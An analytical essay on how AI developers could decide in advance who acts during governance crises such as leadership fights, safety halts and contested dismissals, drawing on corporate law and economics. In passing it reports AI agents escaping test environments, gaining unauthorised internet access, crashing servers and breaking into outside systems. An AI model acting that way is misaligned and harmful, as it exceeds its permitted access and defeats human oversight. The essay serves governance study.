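# Deciding in advance what an AI developer does in a governance crisis

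## What a governance crisis is and who has power in one

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train large AI models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. Like other companies, they have rules about who may decide what, which they rarely need to consult. A governance crisis is an event in which people dispute or do not know who may decide for the company or whether it may continue its work, and delay is harmful.

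Suppose that on a Friday evening an engineer at an AI company finds that a model in training has reached the open internet from a test environment that should have been isolated. The head of safety wants to stop the training run. The head of research says that stopping would waste weeks of computing time and that the team can contain the model while the run continues. The chief executive, who is also one of seven directors, is on a long flight, and another director is not answering the phone. The company has no document naming who makes the final decision. By Monday, somebody will have decided whether to stop the run, without any agreement that the decision was theirs to make. Would the company have done better to write down beforehand who decides, by when, and what happens if nobody does?

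Many problems at a company are not governance crises. Two research leads who quarrel over a release date have an ordinary disagreement, because both accept that the chief executive will settle it. When a data centre fails, delay does harm, but everyone knows that the engineer on call is in charge. A public-relations problem can drive away customers without putting anyone's authority in doubt.

A governance crisis is most easily mistaken for a technical problem. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). In between, the agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical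 of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. That is a sound way to treat an outage, but whether the tests should continue at all was a separate question. No public record shows whether that question reached the board's safety committee before the agents broke into another company's systems.

Three kinds of governance crisis matter most for AI developers. The first is a dispute over leadership, such as the one after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The second concerns a halt, which is when someone orders a stop to a model's training, testing, internal use or release for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026 after agents took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A halt is not a crisis if a chief executive orders it within an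 authority that everyone accepts. The third is a contested dismissal, in which the dismissed person or others dispute the grounds or procedure for the removal from office or employment. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it alleged a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had kept to the working norms of the time.

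One kind of governance crisis can turn into another over a weekend. In the invented company, the head of safety stops the run on Saturday on her own authority. The chief executive lands on Sunday, restarts it and dismisses her for exceeding her powers. She writes to the board that she was really dismissed for raising the alarm. By Monday, three of the seven directors want to remove the chief executive and three do not. The chief executive holds the remaining seat. A rule that sent every safety dispute to the chief executive would have worked on Friday if the telephone connection had been better, but it would have been useless by Sunday night because the chief executive was then a party to the dispute.

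### What each body may lawfully do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law supplies the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. A majority of all directors normally makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote. The five directors the company could reach on Friday evening could have met by telephone and stopped the run, subject to any notice required by the company's rules. They could not have settled it by e-mail, because a decision without a meeting needs the written consent of every director.

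The state's summary of its corporate law, *The Delaware Way*, describes how courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. A board that stops an expensive run, or lets it continue, for honest and considered reasons should therefore face little risk in court.

The chief executive is a company's most senior manager. The board and the bylaws, the company's internal rules, set the chief executive's powers, and the board can ordinarily remove the chief executive. Day to day, the board's control is less apparent, because directors meet only occasionally and the chief executive is there all week. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found a board-level committee overseeing risk at only three. At most of the twelve, the decision to go ahead with a model or hold it back rested largely with the chief executive.

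Shareholders (called stockholders in Delaware) own the company but do not run it. They elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders who are unhappy with how the company is run have to act through the board or replace it. *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) summarises a ruling in which Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a majority stockholder's attempt to appoint a company's officers directly.

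At some AI developers, a foundation or trust has special rights to choose the board's directors, and these rights need not match its financial stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a 26 per cent stake, slightly less than Microsoft's 27, yet it appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board. Accounts differ on whether anyone else can remove an OpenAI director. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation alone appoints and removes them. Not For Private Gain, which compared the completed deal with the original proposal, describes the Foundation as having the exclusive right to appoint directors but sharing the right to remove them. The second account is probably more accurate, and the difference could decide who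 wins a fight over the board.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' financial interests. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may not consider those financial interests at all. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain recounts court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. This is some evidence that the power works, but OpenAI has not published what counts as a "safety and security" matter, and the committee consists of part-time board members with no dedicated staff that outsiders can identify.

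The Foundation's independence is also limited because most of its directors sit on the company board they oversee, so an appeal from one board to the other would mostly reach the same people. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. The Foundation appointed Christiano as a director, and he only observes the company's board.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the company must put in place before proceeding. The framework can't enforce itself, so it is only as strong as the authority of the person who must judge whether a model has reached those capabilities.

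### Power without a vote

In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal did not last. He kept his job because 91 per cent of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025). Those employees had no vote on who led the company, and Microsoft, its largest partner, had no seat on the board. But Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff, as INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* stresses. That offer made the employees' threat credible.

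Investors also have formal tools. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists complaints to management, stockholder votes, lawsuits and the sale of shares. Most of these are slow. Declining to invest in the next funding round can put pressure on a company much sooner, at least if it spends more than it earns.

Suppliers of computing power have similar power over a developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, states that its non-voting stock is held mainly by strategic business partners, so vote counts are a poor measure of their influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. These obligations would continue even if Anthropic paused training.

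Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which means someone can stop the AI system, from institutional control, which means identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A night-shift engineer may have technical control without institutional control. A safety committee may have the authority to stop the system but lack institutional control because it learns of an incident a week late.

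A written rule can allocate legal authority, but several hundred engineers can still leave. At most, the rule can include a plan for their reaction, such as who explains a decision to the staff and how soon.

### The parts of a crisis procedure

A crisis procedure is a written rule, adopted in advance, that specifies who decides what, by when, and what happens if they don't. For the Friday alarm, it might give the safety officer on duty two hours to decide whether to stop a training run if monitoring shows that the model has contacted an outside system. If the officer could not be reached, a named deputy would decide, and if neither had decided by the end of the two hours, the run would stop. The officer would tell the chief executive and the board that night. Training would resume once the board had seen a written explanation of how the model reached the outside system and what now prevents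 it from doing so again.

The trigger is the observable condition that brings the procedure into force, here the contact with an outside system. A tired person should be able to recognise it without having to win an argument. Stock exchanges fix in advance the price fall at which they suspend trading for much the same reason. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying the trigger to the company's own safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Any incident that undermines the argument would start the emergency plan. This covers surprises that no list would include, but someone has to judge what counts as undermining. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a rule never removes discretion, but moves it into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger.

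The decision-maker has to be a person or body that people can reach even at night, with one substitute for absence and another for conflict of interest. Companies tend to forget the second substitute. Decisions that last longer can also require more senior approval. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a scheme for a hypothetical government-backed project in which any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk could start a first halt, and each longer pause would need more senior approval.

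A deadline does little without a default, the outcome that follows if the people responsible don't decide in time. If a company hasn't written one, whatever is already happening continues, so the training run keeps going and the chief executive stays. Corporate law supplies a few defaults. For example, the board fills a vacant office if the bylaws don't cover it. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's charter before its planned share sale let the chief executive break a tied board vote. That rule is sensible for most deadlocks but awkward when the vote concerns the chief executive.

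The duty to inform determines who must hear of the event and when. Often there is no identifiable duty to inform the public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observed that for now AI companies alone decide what people learn about their safety incidents. Stix and colleagues would give detailed information to staff who use the internal system and to selected government agencies, and only an outline to everyone else, partly to avoid encouraging a race between developers.

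The last part is the way back to normal. For a halt, this is the restart condition, which sets out what somebody must show, and to whom, before work resumes. For a leadership dispute, it may be the date an interim chief executive's term ends. Without it, an emergency arrangement can last as long as whoever holds power under it likes, or collapse at the first complaint.

### From plan to law

Documents with the same six parts can differ greatly in strength. In a crisis, a document's strength depends on who can change it and whether that person can do so before the crisis ends.

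| Form | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, such as a checklist or call list | The manager responsible for it | The same day |
| Internal policy, including most safety frameworks | The chief executive or the board | The same day, or at the next board meeting |
| Contract | All the parties together | When the slowest party agrees |
| Bylaw | The stockholders and, at most companies, the board as well | One board meeting or one stockholder vote |
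| Charter provision | The board and the stockholders, followed by a state filing | Usually weeks |
| Law | A legislature | Months or years |

A board can come close to deciding in advance by using its ordinary powers. Delaware law lets directors sign a consent now that takes effect when a stated event occurs, so a board could approve an interim chief executive before it needs one. But every director must sign, any director can withdraw consent until the event happens, and the event must happen within 60 days. A board policy lasts longer, but a later majority can repeal it.

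Rosenbacke and colleagues want a contract that gives an independent supervisor outside the company the power to stop specified work. They argue that publishing a list of who holds which power is useful but doesn't change who holds it. A company can still break the contract and pay for the breach, so the clause that sets the payment deserves as much attention as the promise to let the supervisor stop work.

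Bylaws are usually easier to change than charter provisions. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109* explains that most charters let the board, as well as the stockholders, amend the bylaws, so four directors out of seven could rewrite a bylaw in the middle of the dispute it was meant to settle. To change a charter provision, a company generally needs a board resolution, notice to the stockholders, the votes of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and a filing with the state, under the Delaware Code. If the charter requires a larger majority for some step, removing that requirement takes the same larger majority.

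A company does not control the law, but it may write much of what the law enforces. OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as cyberattack. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California statute, SB 53, and with European rules. Breaking the Frontier Governance Framework exposes the company to penalties under the statute. Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment to stop development appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

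## The case for deciding in advance, and the case against

A company that knows how to make a rule binding still has to judge whether the rule is worth having. The argument in favour has five premises:

1. The kinds of crisis are foreseeable, even though their dates and details are not.
2. Pressure and self-interest distort the choices people make during a crisis.
3. A rule written earlier would lead to better choices.
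4. People would follow the rule when the time came.
5. The rule would gain more than its mistakes cost.

A director could accept that pressure distorts judgement and still vote against a written rule, because a bad rule can do more harm than a rushed decision, and even a good rule is useless if the chief executive ignores it.

### Foreseeing the kind of crisis

An AI developer that expects to face the same decision repeatedly can prepare for it. By autumn 2026, it was foreseeable that a developer might have to stop a training run. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models that September, its second halt in three months, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

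Preparing for the particular event is much harder. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the September halt came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Someone listing dangerous events in August could easily have left that one out, and a procedure that covers only listed events does not help with others.

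Economists faced the same problem with contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that theorists used to model contracts as if the parties could write down everything that might happen. Real contracts leave out important things, so he and Sanford Grossman asked "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They called this the residual control right, and Hart developed the theory further with John Moore.

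In Hart's example, a power plant opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The contract can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later the ash content turns out to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract may allow the mine's owner to supply high-ash coal, and the owner can charge the plant heavily for anything better. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered low-ash coal. The parties can prepare for a problem like this without foreseeing it, as long as they expect their contract to have gaps and settle in advance who decides when they find one.

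A crisis procedure can answer the objection about surprises in one sentence: if something alarming happens that isn't on the list, the safety officer on duty may stop the run for a day. But Hart points out that a mine manager has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine once somebody else can veto them. Researchers whose work a safety officer can stop at any time may also become less ambitious, or leave.

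One compromise is to transfer control only in specified circumstances. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of start-up financing, in which investors may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. The contract specifies when control is transferred, and the investors then decide how to use it.

### Pressure, self-interest and time inconsistency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that business interests can distort decisions about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. In the invented company, the head of research who says that the team can contain the model may well be right, but also stands to lose weeks of work if the run stops. Experiments can test how much time pressure adds to this distortion.

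But calm people may not be better judges. The economist Thomas Schelling spent years studying how people bind their later selves, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) begins with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab, who has lost a leg, so that a blacksmith can burn the wound closed. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them not to do it. Schelling at first thought the sailors were obviously right. Then he noticed how easy this was to believe for someone who was not about to be burned. He tentatively concluded that he could not weigh the pain against saving Ahab's life and was only taking sides.

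A board that writes a halt rule in a quiet month is in Schelling's position, since it isn't about to lose a launch. A partial reply is that directors who already knew the launch date when they estimated the cost of halting should raise that estimate sharply in launch week only if they have learned something new. If the only change is that the date is closer, the earlier estimate deserves more trust.

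Deciding in advance can also help when nobody's judgement is distorted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best available choice at every moment and still end up with a worse result than if it had committed to a plan in advance. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that looks best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

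Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. People know this, so they build, and the government then protects them. Each government decision is sensible when it is made, but the result is houses in the wrong place and a large expense to protect them. A law against building there would have avoided both.

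A stripped-down version of their mathematics shows where the loss comes from. Let *a* be what other people do first, *d* the later decision, and S(a, d) the value of the result. A decision-maker who waits takes *a* as given and chooses *d* so that

∂S/∂d = 0.

But what people did first depended on the decision they expected, so *a* is really a function A(d). The best plan, chosen at the start, therefore satisfies

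∂S/∂d + (∂S/∂a) · A′(d) = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the expected decision on what people do beforehand. By the time the decision comes, people have already acted, so nobody has a reason to count that effect. Kydland and Prescott stress that the result does not depend on stupidity or short-sightedness. It does not require a conflict of interests either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it holds even when all households have identical tastes.

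When people expect an AI company's board to give way under pressure, they can act in ways that increase the pressure. If product teams expect the board to approve any model in launch week, they can announce dates and sign customers early, which makes halting the launch expensive when an alarm comes. Employees also have more reason to threaten mass resignation if they expect directors to give in.

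Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, has a parallel in safety reporting. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that have less reason to invent. A company that promises leniency to engineers who report their own mistakes may likewise be tempted to punish them once it has their reports, and engineers who expect this won't report their mistakes.

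If nobody's earlier behaviour depends on the later decision, the extra term is zero and, on this argument, waiting does no harm. A board's known leniency doesn't make a configuration error more likely unless it has made engineers careless. For purely technical surprises, then, the case for a rule rests mostly on the claim that people judge badly under pressure.

### Rules, standards and a worked example

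Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 miles an hour", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) bases the distinction on whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act or leave that until afterwards. He treats the law's complexity as a separate question.

A rule takes work to write, while a standard takes work each time somebody applies it. This favours rules for things that happen often, such as speeding. Governance crises are rarer, which favours standards, but an hour of careful thought is much harder to spare during a crisis than in an ordinary week.

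AI developers have used both, sometimes in one sentence. Condon quotes OpenAI's promise in September to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training had resumed by late October. The promise is a standard, and an outsider can't tell from it how confident the company had to be, or who had to be confident.

In November Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on improving later ones, as reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The 14 days are a rule, but the wait applies to any model that "advances the frontier", which is a standard. Amodei has also said that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop" (quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026, which argues for a much stronger slowdown).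 That statement is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify a trigger or who would decide.

Rules are often criticized, correctly, for covering some cases they shouldn't and missing others they should. But a company choosing between a rule and discretion should compare the rule with the decisions that the people in charge would actually make during a crisis. An example with invented numbers shows when the rule does better.

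Suppose an alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Continuing after a true alarm causes a loss of 100, and halting causes a loss of 4 whether the alarm is true or false. The expected loss from continuing is 10 per cent of 100, or 10, so the company should halt. It should halt whenever the chance of a true alarm is above 4 per cent. Now suppose a launch deadline makes halting feel like a loss of 12. The same people, with the same information, would then continue because 12 is more than 10.

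| Chance the alarm is true | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of halting | Better choice | Choice under deadline pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4 | Halt | Continue |
| 2% | 2 | 4 | Continue | Continue |

A rule of halting on every alarm saves the company 6 per alarm in the first case and loses it 2 per alarm in the second, where only one alarm in fifty is true. If the trigger catches both kinds of alarm, the rule does better than always continuing as long as more than a quarter are the serious kind found in the first case. Pressure changes the decision only when the chance of a true alarm is between 4 and 12 per cent. Above 12 per cent, even people under pressure halt, and the rule only saves them time.

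The main question is whether 12 is an accurate estimate of the cost of missing the launch. If it is, the people in the room are right and the rule is out of date. That is a reason for the directors to estimate the cost before there is an alarm and to record what they included.

A deeper problem is that directors can have the wrong preferences even when they are calm. Suppose that 80 of the 100 falls on people outside the company, and the directors count only the remaining 20. They will then want to halt only if the chance of a true alarm is above 20 per cent, in a quiet month as much as in launch week. Deciding in advance doesn't correct this, because it only protects a company from preferences that change under pressure. To correct it, somebody outside the company has to help write the rule.

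### Whether anyone would follow the rule

According to Schelling, a legally binding promise needs an addressee. Someone who promises himself never to smoke again can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. The law does little to help people bind themselves in this way. For example, a clinic cannot lawfully hold a guest who asked on arrival to be kept there until he lost weight. A promise of this kind is a vow, and a policy that a board adopts for itself and can repeal at its next meeting is not much more binding.

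Keeping a commitment most of the time isn't enough. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, observes that the "wayward" self needs only occasional control to spoil the other self's plans. A chief executive might follow a halt procedure for most of the year but suspend it during the kind of crisis the board wrote it for.

This is probably the most serious objection to deciding in advance, and the replies only reduce it. One reply is that the company can make its promise to someone else. In Schelling's example, someone who wants to learn discipline joins the army, which has its own interest in holding recruits to their contracts. A developer could make its promise to an outside evaluator or an insurer, though only one that would lose something by releasing it from the promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control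 of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back; the requirement matters most when a developer is no longer willing.

The company can also make breaches easy to see by writing simple, clear rules. For example, "no training while an alarm is open" is harder to evade than "appropriate caution". Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that breaches would be obvious, and Schelling (1984), in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, recommends bright lines and clear definitions.

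A third safeguard is to make the rule slow to change. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years, so that no government could adjust them to suit the moment. They would have allowed faster changes in emergencies. At an AI company, people could use that exception to avoid the delay every time, because every governance crisis feels like an emergency to the people in it. Schelling's advice fits better. He suggested requiring notice before a relapse and letting the person withdraw the notice. A company could delay any override of a halt until a day after all the directors have received the reasons in writing. The delay should not apply to ordering a halt.

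The penalty for breaking the rule must be one that somebody would actually impose. Hart describes a borrower who owes 80 and can pay, but knows that the lender would get only 60 by seizing the assets. The borrower refuses to pay and bargains the debt down towards 60. A chief executive could reason the same way about a rule that requires the company to delete any model it trained during a forbidden period, because directors are unlikely to destroy something that valuable. A smaller penalty, such as taking away the chief executive's control of the next training run, would be more believable.

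### Counting the cost of mistakes

Halting is a serious disadvantage in a race. Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026, although no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post). Competition can change the answer in the worked example. If it raises the actual loss caused by a halt from 4 to 11, the company should continue despite an alarm that has a 10 per cent chance of being true.

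Rivals also limit what a halt can achieve. Lifland argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, which is far more than one company could achieve through its own rules. I think this is a good objection to treating a halt procedure as a solution to the whole problem. It matters less for the Friday alarm, where stopping one run prevents the harm that run might do.

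False alarms waste hours, and staff who have sat through nine pointless halts will also be slower to report the tenth alarm. Some will learn how to avoid setting it off. A company therefore has to keep records of how many alarms turn out to be true, or it can't know whether the first or second row of the table describes its situation.

People can also game a trigger they know in advance. Hart's work on private prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny shows how this happens without anyone breaking a contract. The contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail but are much weaker on the quality of guards, so a contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified ones. If an AI developer's trigger is a score on a dangerous-capability test, a team in a hurry can postpone the test, run it on an earlier version of the model or call the result provisional.

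Test results are often provisional, which makes this hard to police. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the critical threshold for cyberattack in its Preparedness Framework. A rule that applies once a model has reached a threshold leaves open what to do while that is still uncertain. The company can treat an unresolved result, or an overdue test, as if the model had crossed the threshold. The team then gains nothing by delaying, but there are more false alarms.

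A procedure can do harm even if nobody ever uses it, because regulators or staff who trust a company's halt rule may watch the company less closely. Anthropic's waiting period, for example, could sound stronger than it is. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Reuters noted that its 14 days are far shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. The short wait may still be worthwhile as a trial, but outsiders shouldn't watch Anthropic less closely because of it.

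### Fixing the outcome or fixing the process

A company can decide in advance what it will do in a crisis, such as stopping training for a month if a model contacts an outside system. Or it can decide only what process it will follow, as in the procedure for the Friday alarm, which leaves the decision to the safety officer on duty.

Many objections to written rules are to rules that fix an outcome, rather than a process for reaching one. Whoever writes a rule can't foresee the facts of a crisis, but a process leaves the decision to someone who will know them. A trigger prone to false alarms does less harm if it starts a review instead of a month's halt. Directors who write the rule in a calm period need to decide who should weigh the harm of a missed launch, but not how much it matters.

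The worked example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose that every alarm triggers a short stop, with a loss of 0.5, while a reviewer with no stake in the launch examines the evidence. The reviewer orders a full halt, which adds a loss of 4, for nine in ten true alarms and, wrongly, for one in ten false ones. When 10 per cent of alarms are true, this process has a lower average loss per alarm (about 2.2) than always halting (4) or always continuing (10). It also does better than both when only 2 per cent are true, with an average loss of about 1.2, against 4 for always halting and 2 for always continuing.

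That result depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer is no more accurate than a coin toss, the average loss in the 2 per cent case rises to 3.5, and the company would do better to ignore the alarm. A reviewer who shares the launch team's deadline will usually decide to continue, and the short stop will have achieved nothing. Setting the process in advance also doesn't ensure that people obey it, since a chief executive can overrule a safety officer as easily as a rule. People can also game the process by choosing who is on duty.

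OpenAI moved towards a process rule within days of its September halt. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The proposal covers what the documents should include but leaves the decision on whether to continue to whoever reads them. It would have been more useful in August, before the halt, when nobody was waiting to restart.

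Some outcomes do need to be fixed in advance, namely those subject to time inconsistency. A promise of leniency will encourage an engineer to report a mistake only if the engineer can predict the result, and knowing which committee will decide the punishment gives little reassurance. Similarly, product teams deciding whether to sign customers before the safety tests are complete need to know that an early contract won't count as a reason to release the model.

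Every process also has at least one fixed outcome, its default. For a safety alarm, halting is a fairly easy default to choose, because a day's halt delays work by a day, while a model that has copied itself to an outside server may be impossible to recover. A fight over the chief executive has no such low-risk default, because a week with the wrong person in charge can do lasting damage, whichever side is right.

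## How time pressure and written procedures affect decisions

The case for deciding in advance assumes that pressure distorts the choices people make in a crisis and that a rule written earlier leads to better ones. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on students, firefighters and hospital staff rather than company directors. Nearly all of these people wanted the same result as their colleagues. Directors fighting over a chief executive want different results, which limits how far the findings apply to them.

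### Judging a decision

People can judge a decision by its process or by its outcome. In a good process, people find out what they can in the time they have, consider more than one option, and weigh the disadvantages honestly. A good outcome means only that things went well afterwards.

Because of luck, the outcome of a decision can be a poor guide to its quality. In the worked example, a board should continue training after an alarm that has a 2 per cent chance of being true, yet one time in fifty it will suffer the full loss. A careless board may do well for years. If each alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being true, a board that ignores five in a row still has a 59 per cent chance of escaping harm. If it does escape, its directors will probably conclude that they have good judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein warn of this "illusion of skill" in *Conditions for Intuitive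 Expertise* (2009).

A bad outcome isn't enough to show that the decision process was bad. The OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 failed, since he returned within days, but that alone doesn't show that the directors reasoned badly.

Governance crises are too rare for a company to learn much from its own outcomes, so it has to judge a crisis procedure largely by process. This is risky because people can complete every step of a process that does no good.

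### What threat and haste do

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that a threat affects individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. Both changes push them towards what they already know how to do best. In the invented company, the chief executive who lands on Sunday might speak only to the head of research, take the decision away from the staff on duty and restart the run because the company is good at finishing runs.

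If a threat is familiar and people have trained for it, their habitual response is probably correct, and central control makes it faster. Habit becomes a problem when a new threat looks like an old one, as when an engineer treats an AI agent's escape as an ordinary outage.

Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, without new data. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber later tested part of it in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* and found that threats affected organisations' actions as predicted, but opportunities did not. The theory became popular, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that later work has not kept closely to its assumptions. They also want researchers to establish which threats cause rigidity, and under what conditions. Findings on individuals are mixed too. Laycock (2025), in *Complex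 Decision-Making Under Threat*, attributes this partly to experiments in which the threat had little to do with the decision. In a governance crisis, the threat and the decision are closely connected, because the directors' reputations may depend on what they decide.

There is good evidence from research on crises that time pressure harms people's ability to analyse. Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition suggests one reason. An answer usually comes to mind on its own, but checking it takes effort, which is harder to make when people are busy with other demanding tasks. A director who is drafting a press statement during a midnight call will therefore do little checking.

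People often fail to check the first answer that comes to mind, even when they have plenty of time. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5. About half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get this wrong, as do up to 90 per cent at less selective ones.

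A day's halt gives directors time to check their first impression but does not require them to. The halt will be more useful if the procedure names someone who must spend the day looking for evidence against the board's preferred course. The halt also does not remove the threat, because the launch is still at risk on Saturday.

### Experts who decide well at speed

Klein has long studied people who decide well under pressure. He and his colleagues found that the commanders of firefighting crews usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to choose between two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire from experience, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a flaw, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another option only if they could not easily fix the first. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. Other researchers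 found that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

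When the two compared their work, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The situation must offer reliable cues, as a burning building often does before it collapses. The person must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

Directors in a fight over a chief executive meet neither condition. Most will face no more than one such crisis in a career, and the feedback from it is poor because nobody learns what would have happened if the board had decided the other way. The cues are also poor, because directors have to guess whether staff will resign and investors will hold firm. That resembles long-range political forecasting, at which experts do no better than untrained newspaper readers, though predicting a few days ahead may be easier.

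Directors can make a wrong suspicion come true by acting on it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Similarly, a board that wrongly suspects its chief executive of disloyalty and starts meeting in secret may make the executive disloyal.

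Experience in other matters can make directors too confident in a governance crisis. According to Kahneman and Klein, most professionals are expert at some of their tasks but not others, and have trouble telling which are which. A director who has judged a dozen acquisitions well may feel equally sure when judging a disputed dismissal for the first time.

The safety officer on duty is better placed to learn from experience. A developer that runs many agents may have alarms every week, and an investigation can often establish within days whether an alarm was real. An officer who hears each result can learn from it. This is a reason to give the first decision on a halt to someone who handles alarms regularly, rather than to the most senior person available. However, the officer's skill will cover only familiar kinds of alarm. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who had no chance to learn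 how a skyscraper would burn with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical methods such as fixed formulas. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But building a formula requires many similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. An AI developer may eventually have all of these for alarms in its test environments, but it will never have them for leadership disputes. In those disputes, a written procedure can specify who votes and when, but the voters still have to use their own judgement.

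### Crisis checklists and compulsory checklists

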